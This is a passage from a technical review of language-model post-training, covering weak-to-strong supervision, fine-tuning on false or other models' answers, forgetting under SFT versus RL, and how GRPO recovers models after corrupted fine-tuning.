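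The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. Finally, the researchers randomly flipped some of a weak supervisor's labels. The student's accuracy ended up close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, which suggests that training averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

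In a further test, the researchers made copying trivially easy by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, PGR was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Burns and colleagues worry that future models will predict human mistakes much more easily than the students in these experiments predicted a small model's. If so, their main results are too optimistic about human supervision.

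Two-label tasks are also a narrow test. Yang and colleagues tried weak supervision on maths problems, with Llama 2 70B as the student and three much smaller models as supervisors. Fine-tuning on all of a weak model's solutions worked poorly, and the confidence loss doesn't extend naturally to free-form answers. They therefore had the student solve the same problems with a few examples in its prompt, and kept only the problems where its final answer matched the weak model's.

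This filter needs no answer key. It removes most scattered errors, because two models rarely reach the same wrong number by accident. It can't catch a mistake that both models make, so if the student also overlooked "twice", the answer 15 would stay in the data. The researchers report a gain of 26.99 points on GSM8K over training on everything, with Gemma 2B as the supervisor. On OlympicArena, a much harder benchmark, their full method, which adds a round of preference training, beat plain fine-tuning by only 3.19 points.

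### False instruction data

Weak models are right some of the time, and their errors depend on the question. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, controlled the share of false targets directly. The data contained about 20,000 examples from nine existing datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and reasoning. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the correct answer and another for a wrong option chosen at random. Cho then fine-tuned LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 (13 billion parameters each) on versions of the data with different shares of false answers.

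| False targets | LLaMA 1, MMLU (%) | LLaMA 2, MMLU (%) | LLaMA 2, average of all benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.72 | 55.05 | 56.23 |
| 0% | 53.00 | 57.49 | 57.00 |
| 25% | 49.97 | 54.41 | 55.80 |
| 50% | 48.06 | 52.73 | 54.11 |
| 75% | 39.39 | 49.28 | 51.08 |
| 100% | 26.45 | 19.74 | 45.70 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. LLaMA 2's score on it fell gradually until 75% of the targets were false, then collapsed. The worked example helps explain the collapse. If 75% of the targets for a four-option question are false and spread evenly over the wrong options, each option, including the right one, appears in a quarter of the targets. A model that imitated these targets perfectly would learn nothing about which option to choose. LLaMA 2 still scored 49.28%, which must come mainly from pretraining.

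At 100%, the targets do carry information, because a model could learn from them to avoid the right option, even though each wrong option was random. LLaMA 2 scored 19.74%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and a model can score reliably below chance only if it has some ability to tell which option is right. When Cho asked this model which planet humans live on, it chose the Sun, with the explanation that the Sun is the largest object in the solar system and provides heat and light.

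Cho describes the model as intentionally giving false answers, which goes beyond the evidence. A learned habit of avoiding the most plausible option would produce the same scores. LLaMA 1 ended near chance rather than below it, so the pattern was less clear in the weaker model.

The damage also varied by task. When the training data went from entirely true to entirely false, LLaMA 2's score fell by less than a point on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model picks the natural continuation of a passage. Multi-step maths seems to suffer more, judging by Misra and colleagues' experiment with corrupted solutions.

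Cho also retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on true data. The model regained much of its lost performance on most benchmarks, but still did worse than a model trained on true data from the start. Most of the knowledge had evidently survived, even though the model had stopped using it to answer correctly.

### Copying a better model's style

A model can also go wrong by imitating answers that are better than its own. In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's replies, and some claimed their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, most of them from conversations users posted online.

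Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after. A second reply from ChatGPT itself also used a list 83% of the time. The share of replies that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

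Factual accuracy did not follow. The researchers measured it on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar short questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The broad conversations lowered both models' scores, but some of this drop may be due to format, since the test counts only exact matches with a short reference answer. Format may also explain some of the gain from narrow data, since 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs teach a model any facts they contain but also teach it to answer briefly. Gudibande and colleagues also found no improvement on MMLU or on coding. Their results are good evidence that broad imitation added little or no ability, and weaker evidence that it removed any.

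In one example of the kind of error the raters missed, the imitation model was asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Like ChatGPT, it opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but its content was entirely wrong. The researchers suggest that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess, and they recommend improving the base model rather than collecting more imitation data.

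### Targets beyond the model's knowledge

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the guessing explanation more directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They treated each target as a set of separate claims and tried to keep only those the base model already knew, a method they call knowledge-aligned SFT. Their data was 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and their main base model was Qwen 3 4B.

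The researchers compared four ways of making the targets fit the model's knowledge. One, FLAME, replaces the targets with the base model's own answers. Another, UNITcut, removes claims that the model assigns a low probability. A third, Evidence Rewrite, also starts from the model's own answers, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and has another model rewrite the answer using only the supported claims. FLAME and Evidence Rewrite keep the original target when a prompt doesn't require outside knowledge, such as a request for a summary.

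Recall Rewrite, the researchers' preferred method, tests the base model on each claim in the original target. A stronger model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. Of the claims that required knowledge, 79.4% passed this test. If too little of a target is left to answer the prompt, the rewritten target can be a refusal.

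After SFT, the researchers asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Training targets | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite scored even better on FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy, raising the score from 34.1 to 76.4, but this version of the measure counts a refusal as fully accurate, and the model refused half of the requests. It also made only about half as many true claims. Becker and colleagues therefore describe the result as more cautious answering rather than better recall of facts.

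UNITcut removed claims the model was unsure of. The number of supported claims barely changed, while unsupported claims, judging by the percentages, fell from about 9,000 to 6,100. The model therefore made fewer false statements without becoming less informative. FLAME didn't help, probably because the base model's own answers contain false claims, and SFT reinforces those too.

To isolate the effect of unknown facts, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the 302 refusals the same and varied only the share of claims in the targets that the model knew. When it knew all of them, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5% when it knew half of them and only slightly lower, 39.1%, when it knew none.

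Refusals fell from 214 to 13 and then to 4, although every version contained the same number of example refusals. This is probably because the fully known targets consistently taught the model to answer when it has the facts and refuse when it doesn't. Unknown claims in the other answers contradict that rule. The experiment covered one base model and one dataset, and the fully known targets also contained more claims each (16.5 on average, versus 12.6 when all were unknown).

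Unknown facts may not be the only cause of these errors. Kaplan and colleagues (2026), whose work Becker and colleagues discuss, attribute them to forgetting, in which new training interferes with facts the model had already stored. Whichever explanation is right, later training can reduce the errors. In the published versions of OLMo 3 7B, the share of supported claims in biographies was 30.7% after SFT, 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RL with verifiable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 229 over these stages, so greater caution probably also accounts for part of this improvement.

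### Whether SFT itself is at fault

These experiments do not show that SFT is a weak method. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a position paper without experiments, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the form of the SFT loss does not depend on where the targets come from. A developer can use the same loss on a contractor's rushed answers, solutions that a program has verified, or answers found by a long search.

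They describe SFT with an "effective energy", a quantity that is lower for answers that training favours:

E(x, y) = −β log [ p_demo(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here p_demo is the probability of answer y among the targets for prompt x, p₀ is its probability under the base model, and β is a positive constant. An answer that is more common among the targets than in the base model's output has negative energy and becomes more likely.

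The formula shows why the same targets can help one model and harm another on the roommates problem. The targets give the correct answer, 25, with a probability of 0.4. Imitating them perfectly doubles the chance of a correct answer for a base model that starts at 0.2, but halves it for a stronger model that starts at 0.8.

The stronger model can still outperform its supervisor if it doesn't learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly. Li and Liu distinguish between eliciting a capability, which makes an answer the model could already practically produce more likely, and creating a capability that was out of reach. Weak-to-strong generalization fits the first description. Burns and colleagues similarly reason that the supervisor only has to elicit what the stronger model can already do, not teach it the task.

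Li and Liu concede that SFT has no direct way to discover better behaviour that narrow or low-quality demonstrations leave out. They therefore blame the data rather than the method, which does little to help a developer who has only weak answers. But the distinction matters when comparing SFT with RL. If SFT uses weak demonstrations while RL samples many answers and checks them with a program, RL may win because of the extra answers and the checking. Li and Liu suggest also running SFT on answers selected by the same checker, which would help separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

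## Ability lost by imitating another model's style

SFT can weaken a model even when the targets contain no mistakes of the kind the test measures. A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, mentioned earlier, shows this with training data almost unrelated to the tests. The researchers had one model (the teacher) answer everyday prompts from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and fine-tuned a different model (the student) on the replies. They call this off-model SFT. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

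They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU, where each answer is a single token, and on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions such as a word limit. Some students did much worse on MATH-500 and on Olympiad problems, both of which generally need long written solutions. The loss varied a great deal between student-teacher pairs, and within MATH-500 it was larger on harder problems.

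A small drop in accuracy at each step would produce this pattern. Suppose the training lowers a student's chance of getting any one step right from 99% to 97%. Its accuracy on one-step questions falls by only two points, which is easy to miss, but its chance of getting every step right in a 30-step solution falls from 74% to 40%.

Removing the few simple maths problems in Alpaca made no difference, so the students had not simply copied bad mathematics. Chance alone can move a score near 50% by about seven points in either direction on a test of 200 problems, so the small differences between pairs mean little.

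### A weak teacher, improbable text or noisy weights

The researchers considered four explanations, starting with the obvious one, that the student imitates a less able teacher. Although the replies concern ordinary matters, a student might still infer from them how capable their author is and perform at that level. Across the pairs, students lost more ability when the teacher was weaker. However, the fitted line predicts a substantial loss even when teacher and student are equally good at the task, and it reaches zero only when the teacher is ahead by 0.13, apparently 13 percentage points. The Qwen models also lost ability under stronger teachers, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which further suggests that imitating a weaker teacher doesn't fully explain the loss.

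Much of the link with teacher strength comes from the Llama models. They are poor at maths, and training on their replies tends to damage other students, but their style could be the cause as easily as their weakness. Without them, the correlation drops to 0.389. If that is an ordinary correlation coefficient, teacher strength explains about 15% of the variation among the remaining pairs.

Another possibility is that text the student finds improbable might damage its abilities by causing large updates. The researchers measured the perplexity of each teacher's replies under the student and found only a weak correlation with the loss of ability. They also fine-tuned students on lists of three-digit numbers the teacher had written to continue a sequence. These lists had higher perplexity than the chat replies but did much less damage.

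The number lists are weaker evidence than they look, because perplexity also reflects the entropy of the targets, which training can't reduce. If a list consists of random three-digit numbers, even a perfect predictor gives each one a probability of 1 in 900, so perplexity is high even for a model that needs no change. A chat reply in a strange style can have lower perplexity and still change the model more. The experiment is therefore evidence against perplexity as the cause, but not against distance from the student's own way of writing.

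The third explanation is that SFT on another model's text adds something like random noise to the weights, which should make the student worse everywhere. To test this, the researchers trained on an equal mix of examples tagged mode A and mode B, where only the mode B examples taught the teacher's style. The student did worse with mode B in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) but kept its original ability with mode A. Since the same weights produced both results, the training had taught a habit tied to a context and had not damaged the model as a whole.

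### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that off-model SFT pushes the student into a style of reasoning it is bad at using. By style they mean the phrases, order of steps, checks and notation a model usually uses to solve problems. For example, a Qwen model has had RL on solutions written in its own style. Once SFT on Llama replies has removed its usual notation and headings, it has to solve problems in a style that RL never trained it to use.

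One test of this was to start the student's solution with text written by the same model before SFT. A Qwen model trained on Llama replies recovered quickly with this help. Some improvement would be expected because the opening gives away part of the solution, so the researchers gave the same Qwen openings to Llama models for comparison. The Llama models improved much more slowly, so the damaged Qwen model was evidently benefiting from more than being given part of the solution.

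Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. The researchers trained two of them on another model's replies with reasoning switched off, then tested them with it switched on. The loss of ability was smaller, which further supports the view that the harm lies in the reasoning text, since this training left that text alone.

They also tried inoculation prompting. They put ten examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them at test time. The aim was for the student to produce the teacher's style by following the examples, so that it would absorb less of the style into its weights. This gave some protection to Qwen-235B and a DeepSeek model but less to Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. Control examples written by a Qwen model never protected a student.

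In a last experiment, the researchers told each model to talk like a pirate, collected its replies, and trained it on them without that instruction. Although pirate talk is very different from a model's normal voice, the training did almost no harm except on IFEval, which directly penalises some effects of talking like a pirate. A change in tone alone therefore does not explain the loss of ability. A pirate version of a Qwen answer presumably keeps Qwen's order of steps and checks, which a Llama answer lacks.

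The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests is decisive alone. The post has not been peer-reviewed, and most of the follow-up experiments used a single teacher, Llama-8B.

### How shallow the damage is

The researchers call the damage shallow because a small amount of training reverses it. They took students that had learned from Llama-8B and trained them on chat replies that the same students had written before that SFT. Their performance usually recovered quickly. The replies had nothing to do with competition maths, so they could not have retaught it, and the ability must have survived in the weights while the students failed to use it. If the damage were deep, the ability would be gone and the students would have to relearn it from maths problems.

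The recovery is good evidence that the damaged student is still close to the original model, but it doesn't show that style caused the damage. Training on a model's old replies pulls all of its behaviour back towards what it was, including its reasoning style, so the student would also recover if the damage had another cause.

Repeated sampling recovers less of the lost ability. The researchers let Qwen-30B attempt each Olympiad problem up to 64 times, before and after training on Llama-8B's replies. The gap between the two versions narrowed with more attempts but did not close. Either some solutions had become too rare to appear in 64 tries, or part of the damage went beyond making solutions rarer. RL with GRPO on Olympiad problems restored some students but not others, though the researchers suspect better settings would have helped.

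LoRA could have made the damage look shallow, since it limits how the weights can change. The researchers repeated the main experiments on models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, this time training all the weights. The Qwen students again lost ability only in mode B, and training on their own old replies again restored it in full. Llama-70B did worse in both modes and recovered only partly. The researchers suggest that it had trouble telling its own replies from those of Llama-8B, though they can't explain why this would matter only when all the weights change.

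### Science questions and code

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, a July 2026 follow-up, de la Fuente and Conmy separated a reply's style from its content more carefully. They started with two sets of replies written by GPT-4.1, had different models rewrite them, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version. They then tested the trained models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that reward long reasoning.

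| Model that rewrote the replies | Student's GPQA score (%) |
|---|---|
| No SFT | 72.7–74.2 |
| The student itself | 67.2 and 68.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative | 67.5 and 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 or Sonnet-5 | 57.1–60.4 |

A more capable rewriter did not help unless it wrote like the student. Fine-tuning on even the student's own rewrites lowered its score by about five points, so part of the loss comes from the fine-tuning and not from another model's style. Unlike the LessWrong researchers, de la Fuente and Conmy found that the loss was larger when the text was more improbable for the student. Their comparison used one student and kept the starting replies fixed, which removes much of the variation that could have hidden such a link. They caution that the rewriter changed along with the improbability of the text, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

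Their results on other tests only partly match the earlier study. On 400 MMLU questions, they saw no clear difference between the student's rewrites and another model's, as in the earlier study. On 400 maths problems, fine-tuning lowered the score by a similar amount whichever model did the rewriting, whereas the LessWrong researchers had found some of their largest losses in maths. The effect seems to depend on the student, the prompts and the test, but nobody has worked out how.

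They also trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 replies, with reasoning, from a Claude Opus model. With LoRA, its GPQA score fell from about 70% to 48%. When they trained all the weights, it fell to 50.5%, and the share of replies with a final answer fell from about 98% to 71%. The fine-tuned model was also less accurate on the questions it finished, scoring lower than the original model did on the same questions. Dividing each model's score by its share of finished replies hides this loss, giving 71% both before and after SFT, because the fine-tuned model tended to leave the harder questions unfinished. Allowing longer replies didn't help, because the fine-tuned models either answered early or not at all.

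A LoRA version of Qwen3-32B recovered to 71.2% after further training on Qwen3-32B's own replies to generic prompts, which supports the claim that the damage is shallow. It matters which model writes the replies. When the researchers mixed 2,956 generic examples into the training from the start, the model scored 71.7% with its own answers and 38.9% with Sonnet's answers to the same prompts. They ran this comparison only once, but a 33-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

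Code gives the clearest example of good content in the wrong style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on solutions to 80,000 programming questions, some of them repeated, with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as teacher. They varied which model wrote which part of each solution and tested the student on two sets of programming problems.

| Author of the training solutions | LiveCodeBench-V5 (%) | OJBench (%) |
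|---|---|---|
| No further SFT | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Teacher throughout | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 47.9 | 12.5 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| Student throughout, shown the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| Teacher's ideas joined by student's phrases, student's final answer | 62.9 | 25.4 |

In the version that worked, the teacher wrote the substance of the reasoning and the student wrote the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", which contribute nothing to the solution. In the harmful version, the teacher wrote all the reasoning. The student wrote the final answer in both, so the two datasets differed mainly in the connecting phrases, but the LiveCodeBench score was 15 points higher with the first.

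The other rows fit the theory less well. The LessWrong researchers found less harm when training left the reasoning alone, but Qwen3-8B had its worst LiveCodeBench score when only the final answers came from the teacher. The final answer in a programming test contains the code, so changing it may matter more than in a maths problem, where it is one number. Training also lowered both scores when the student wrote the solutions itself after seeing the teacher's answers.

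### Forgetting with on-policy and off-policy data

Off-model data is one kind of off-policy data. The pirate replies were also off-policy, because the student would not have written them without the instruction, but they were not off-model. There is a larger body of work on how much a model forgets when it learns a new task from each source of data. Most of it compares SFT on another model's answers with RL, in which the model learns from its own answers.

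Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same score on the new task, RL left performance on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT reduced it substantially. They looked for a quantity that would predict the loss and settled on the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task:

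forgetting ≈ f( average over new-task prompts of KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) )

In a small image-classification experiment, a curve of this kind explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the curve explained 71%, which is still high, but other causes may also contribute.

A small example shows why RL stays closer to the starting model. Suppose a model solves a problem in its own style with probability 0.40, solves it in another model's style with probability 0.01, and otherwise gets it wrong. RL with a right-or-wrong reward can raise the probability of the correct answers without changing their proportions, so the final probabilities are about 0.98 for its own style and 0.02 for the other. After SFT on the other model's answers, they are 0 and 1. Both trained models are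 always right, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 after RL and 4.6 after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL of this kind converges on the always-correct model closest to the starting point.

Two further experiments show that forgetting depends more on the data than on the training method. An RL method that trained the model only on its own correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, which also uses the model's wrong answers. A method that used wrong answers from an outside source caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the image experiment, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

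This generalizes the style explanation. Another model's replies differ greatly from the student's own, so fitting them requires a large change in the student, and large changes disturb other abilities. This doesn't explain why only long reasoning, or only prompts tagged mode B, would be affected, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain how a large change causes forgetting.

SFT on a model's own answers can still reduce its ability on other tasks. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. They compared SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B, SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written before training, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO caused no noticeable loss on other tasks, but SFT on the model's own answers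 did. In the instruction-following experiments, SFT on the larger model's answers caused an even greater loss.

This seems to contradict the LessWrong study, in which training a student on its own replies repaired it. But those damaged students were returning to a style they had recently left, while Chen and colleagues were training healthy models to score higher on one task. Answers collected at the start of training also stop being on-policy once the model begins to change. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused much less forgetting.

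The gap between RL and SFT is less clear-cut in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rajani, Gema and colleagues. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school-level maths questions, using either GRPO or SFT on solutions by DeepSeek R1, a much stronger reasoning model.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | SFT, one pass (%) | SFT, three passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35 | 40 | 32 | 42 |
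| GSM8K | 80 | 78 | 73 | 56 |
| MMLU | 62 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| IFEval (whole prompts) | 68 | 47 | 22 | 33 |

SFT gave the best result on MATH-500 and the worst on GSM8K, although both are maths tests. IFEval scores collapsed after SFT, whereas they had mostly held in the LessWrong study. RL also lowered them in this study. The training prompts required a particular tag layout, and the researchers kept the same instructions for the tests, so some of the IFEval loss may come from a formatting habit. The researchers also tried freezing parts of the network to preserve its knowledge, but the results were inconclusive.

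Other comparisons are consistent with the main result. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), SFT of Qwen3-14B-Base on a teacher's maths solutions left its scores on non-reasoning tests flat or lower, while RL on the same questions raised nearly all of them. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports that in medicine, SFT added knowledge but weakened reasoning, while RL improved both.

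The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, complicates all such comparisons. Rajani and colleagues used a rate about 50 times higher for SFT than for GRPO because each method worked poorly at the other's setting, and they name this as a limitation. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability under SFT, though it does not eliminate it in every case, and that the model learns the new task about as well. Chen and colleagues, however, found that with a rate ten times lower the model forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. A developer who sees a model lose ability after off-model SFT should therefore try a lower rate before attributing the loss to the teacher's style, but should expect this to solve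 only part of the problem.

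## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards after poor fine-tuning

RL with verifiable rewards scores the model's own answers and doesn't give it better ones to copy. A model damaged by poor SFT can therefore recover only if it still gets some problems right, and the more often it does, the faster it can learn.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

GRPO, the RL method in most of these experiments, repeats four steps:

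1. The model samples a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training code turns each reward into a score, the advantage, by comparing it with the rest of the group.
4. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive score more likely, and those of answers with a negative score less likely.

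The score in the third step is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full objective, which adds two restraints. One removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in a single update. The other is the KL penalty described earlier, multiplied by a constant β.

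The right answer to the roommates problem is 25. If two of eight sampled answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. The scores for other groups of eight are as follows.

| Right answers in the group | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
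| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives a rare right answer a large positive score, so it can build on an ability the model seldom shows. When all eight answers are wrong, however, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero. (The formula gives zero divided by zero, so training code adds a small constant to the denominator.) An answer of 20 gets the same score as "banana", so the update favours neither. Only the KL penalty still pulls on the model, drawing it back towards the SFT model. Scores are also zero when all eight answers are right, but then the model has little left to learn about that problem.

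*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each answer has probability p of being right, a group of K independent answers contains at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With eight answers per group, a model that is right 30% of the time gets at least one right answer in 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% of its groups, while a model that is right 2% of the time does so in only 15%. Sampling 16 answers per group raises that 15% to 28% but doubles the sampling compute.

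These figures assume that p is the same for every problem. A model could also average 30% by always solving three problems in ten and never solving the other seven, and it would then learn nothing from any group. Rahman and colleagues guard against this by sampling 16 answers to each problem before training and dropping problems where none or all of the answers are right. Their smaller models never solved any of one set of graph puzzles, so they used only larger models for that set. A model may later solve problems it could not solve at first, because practice on easier problems can carry over to harder ones, as Malladi and colleagues note.

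*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that SFT quality is the ceiling for RL. On this view, RL might take a model from 10% to 80% on maths problems but will make no progress from 0%. The arithmetic implies that RL needs some right answers to start from, but not that the model with the best SFT score will also finish best.

### Format and the chance of a right answer

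The reward program can reward only answers it can parse, so p, like the test scores discussed earlier, is the rate of correct answers multiplied by the rate of readable ones. If a base model works out the right answer 30% of the time but writes it in the required layout only 5% of the time, p is 1.5%, and only 11% of its groups of eight answers contain a rewarded one.

Now suppose SFT on bad solutions cuts the model's accuracy from 30% to 10% but teaches it to use the layout 95% of the time. Its p rises to 9.5%, and 55% of its groups contain a rewarded answer, nearly five times the share before SFT. If good solutions had taught the layout equally well and left accuracy at 30%, 93% of groups would contain a rewarded answer, so the quality of the targets still affects how quickly RL can begin.

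A similar problem occurs when models learn to use software tools, because an invalid call gets no result. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO without SFT, its reward fell almost to zero and stayed there. The model struggled to write valid tool calls and keep multi-turn conversations coherent. After SFT, the same training brought the reward close to its maximum. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from learning the format, because the SFT examples also showed the model how to solve the tasks.

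### Corrupted arithmetic, then GRPO

Misra and colleagues separated the two by deliberately corrupting the content of the targets. To find out what errors their model, OLMo-2 1B, makes, they briefly trained it with SFT and then GRPO, and collected 601 wrong answers. Two of the researchers classified these by hand, and the six error types listed earlier covered 93.51% of them.

A program planted one error of a chosen type in a GSM8K solution and recalculated the later lines. In one problem, 12 students have brown eyes, so the class has 12 × 3/2 = 18 students. An operator error replaces the division with multiplication, giving 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 as the final answer. The method worked on 6,913 of the 7,473 training solutions and failed on those that skipped or implied a step.

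The experiment combined six types of error, two positions for the error (the first or last equation), three choices of what was wrong (the reasoning, the final answer or both), and ten shares of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100%. These 360 combinations, plus one set of correct solutions for comparison, produced 361 SFT models. Each model then underwent GRPO on the full, uncorrupted GSM8K dataset, with eight answers per problem and β set to 0.01.

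Full corruption of the solutions lowered the average score after SFT from 43.61% to 13.80%. After GRPO, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption, within half a point of the 60.71% reached when SFT used correct solutions. Even the worst single configuration was only 1.83 points below 60.71%.

The team also tried sets of only 8 to 256 "form-only" examples, which are three-line sums in tags, like the earlier 655 + 115 example. The sums were correct in one version and wrong in the other.

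| SFT before GRPO | Score after GRPO (pass@2, %) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71 |
| Fully corrupted GSM8K solutions (average) | about 60 |
| Eight three-line examples, sums right | 60.93 |
| Eight three-line examples, sums wrong | 69.30 |

Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the model the form of an answer and RL then finds reasoning that works. They suggest that gold solutions did worse than three-line sums because long SFT on detailed solutions ties the model to one way of working and leaves RL less room to find better ones.

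Every configuration recovered under GRPO, which is surprising because the worst SFT model started at 0.04%, 43.57 points below the gold one. At that accuracy, only about one group of eight in 300 would contain a right answer, so GRPO should have stalled.

The likely explanation is how the researchers corrupted the targets. Scores fell most when correct reasoning came with a wrong final answer, and the test checks only the number after the final marker. A model trained on such targets could work out 72 correctly and then write something else on the last line. GRPO would only have to teach it to copy the number from the line above, and a few early successes might be enough. Part of the fall to 13.80% is therefore probably due to the model learning to write a wrong last line, rather than losing its ability to do arithmetic. Scores also fell when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong,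 so this can't explain the whole fall.

### How far "form, then function" holds

The eight sums and the full set of gold solutions differ in both their content and the amount of training they provide. At four examples per update and four passes through the data, eight examples give 8 updates, while 6,913 give about 6,900. The gold model might have finished lower because its targets contained detailed reasoning, or because it had hundreds of times as much SFT. Misra and colleagues acknowledge both differences, but they didn't run SFT on eight real GSM8K solutions, which would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

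The two runs with eight examples also differ by more than eight points, with the run trained on wrong sums scoring higher. The theory does not predict this difference, since both sets of examples have the same form. The paper reports no repeated runs or random seeds, so chance is a plausible explanation. Each GRPO run took under three GPU-hours, so repeating these two would have taken little compute.

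Still, the case for short, form-only SFT holds without the 69.30% run. Apart from the eight correct sums, nearly all the form-only sets led to higher final scores than any of the 361 GSM8K sets. Those 361 runs also provide a rough check on chance, because their final scores were close together. The main finding that corrupted solutions did little lasting harm is well supported for this model and test, but the exact ranking of the smallest sets is not.

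The 35.00% for GRPO without SFT is harder to interpret because the researchers don't report how many of the model's answers the evaluator could parse. The evaluator accepts an answer only after the right marker, and the researchers describe this model's reasoning as poorly formatted. With 32 tries per problem, the model reached 80.1% and the other models were less than ten points ahead, whereas the best form-only models led it by 39 points with a single try. So the model could produce most of the right answers, but not reliably, and some of the shortfall may be due to formatting.

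Misra and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a model's score after SFT and its score after GRPO (r between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on the number of tries). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all of the models' final scores were within a couple of points of each other, which left hardly any variation for the SFT scores to predict.

These results come from one small model and one set of school maths problems, which the base model could already partly solve. The corruption left the order of steps intact, and Li and colleagues had found that shuffling or deleting steps did more harm than wrong numbers. The rewards also came from a clean answer key for the same problems that the corrupted solutions covered, which a developer whose demonstrations are full of mistakes may not have.

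### Using SFT scores to predict the final result

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, studied the same question with larger models and SFT data of more ordinary quality. They varied how many worked solutions they used for SFT, which ones they chose and how often they repeated them, then applied GRPO and averaged the results over seven maths benchmarks. The project used more than a million GPU-hours. They ran RL at least four times for each recipe and reported the best result, which raises every score and hides how much the runs varied.

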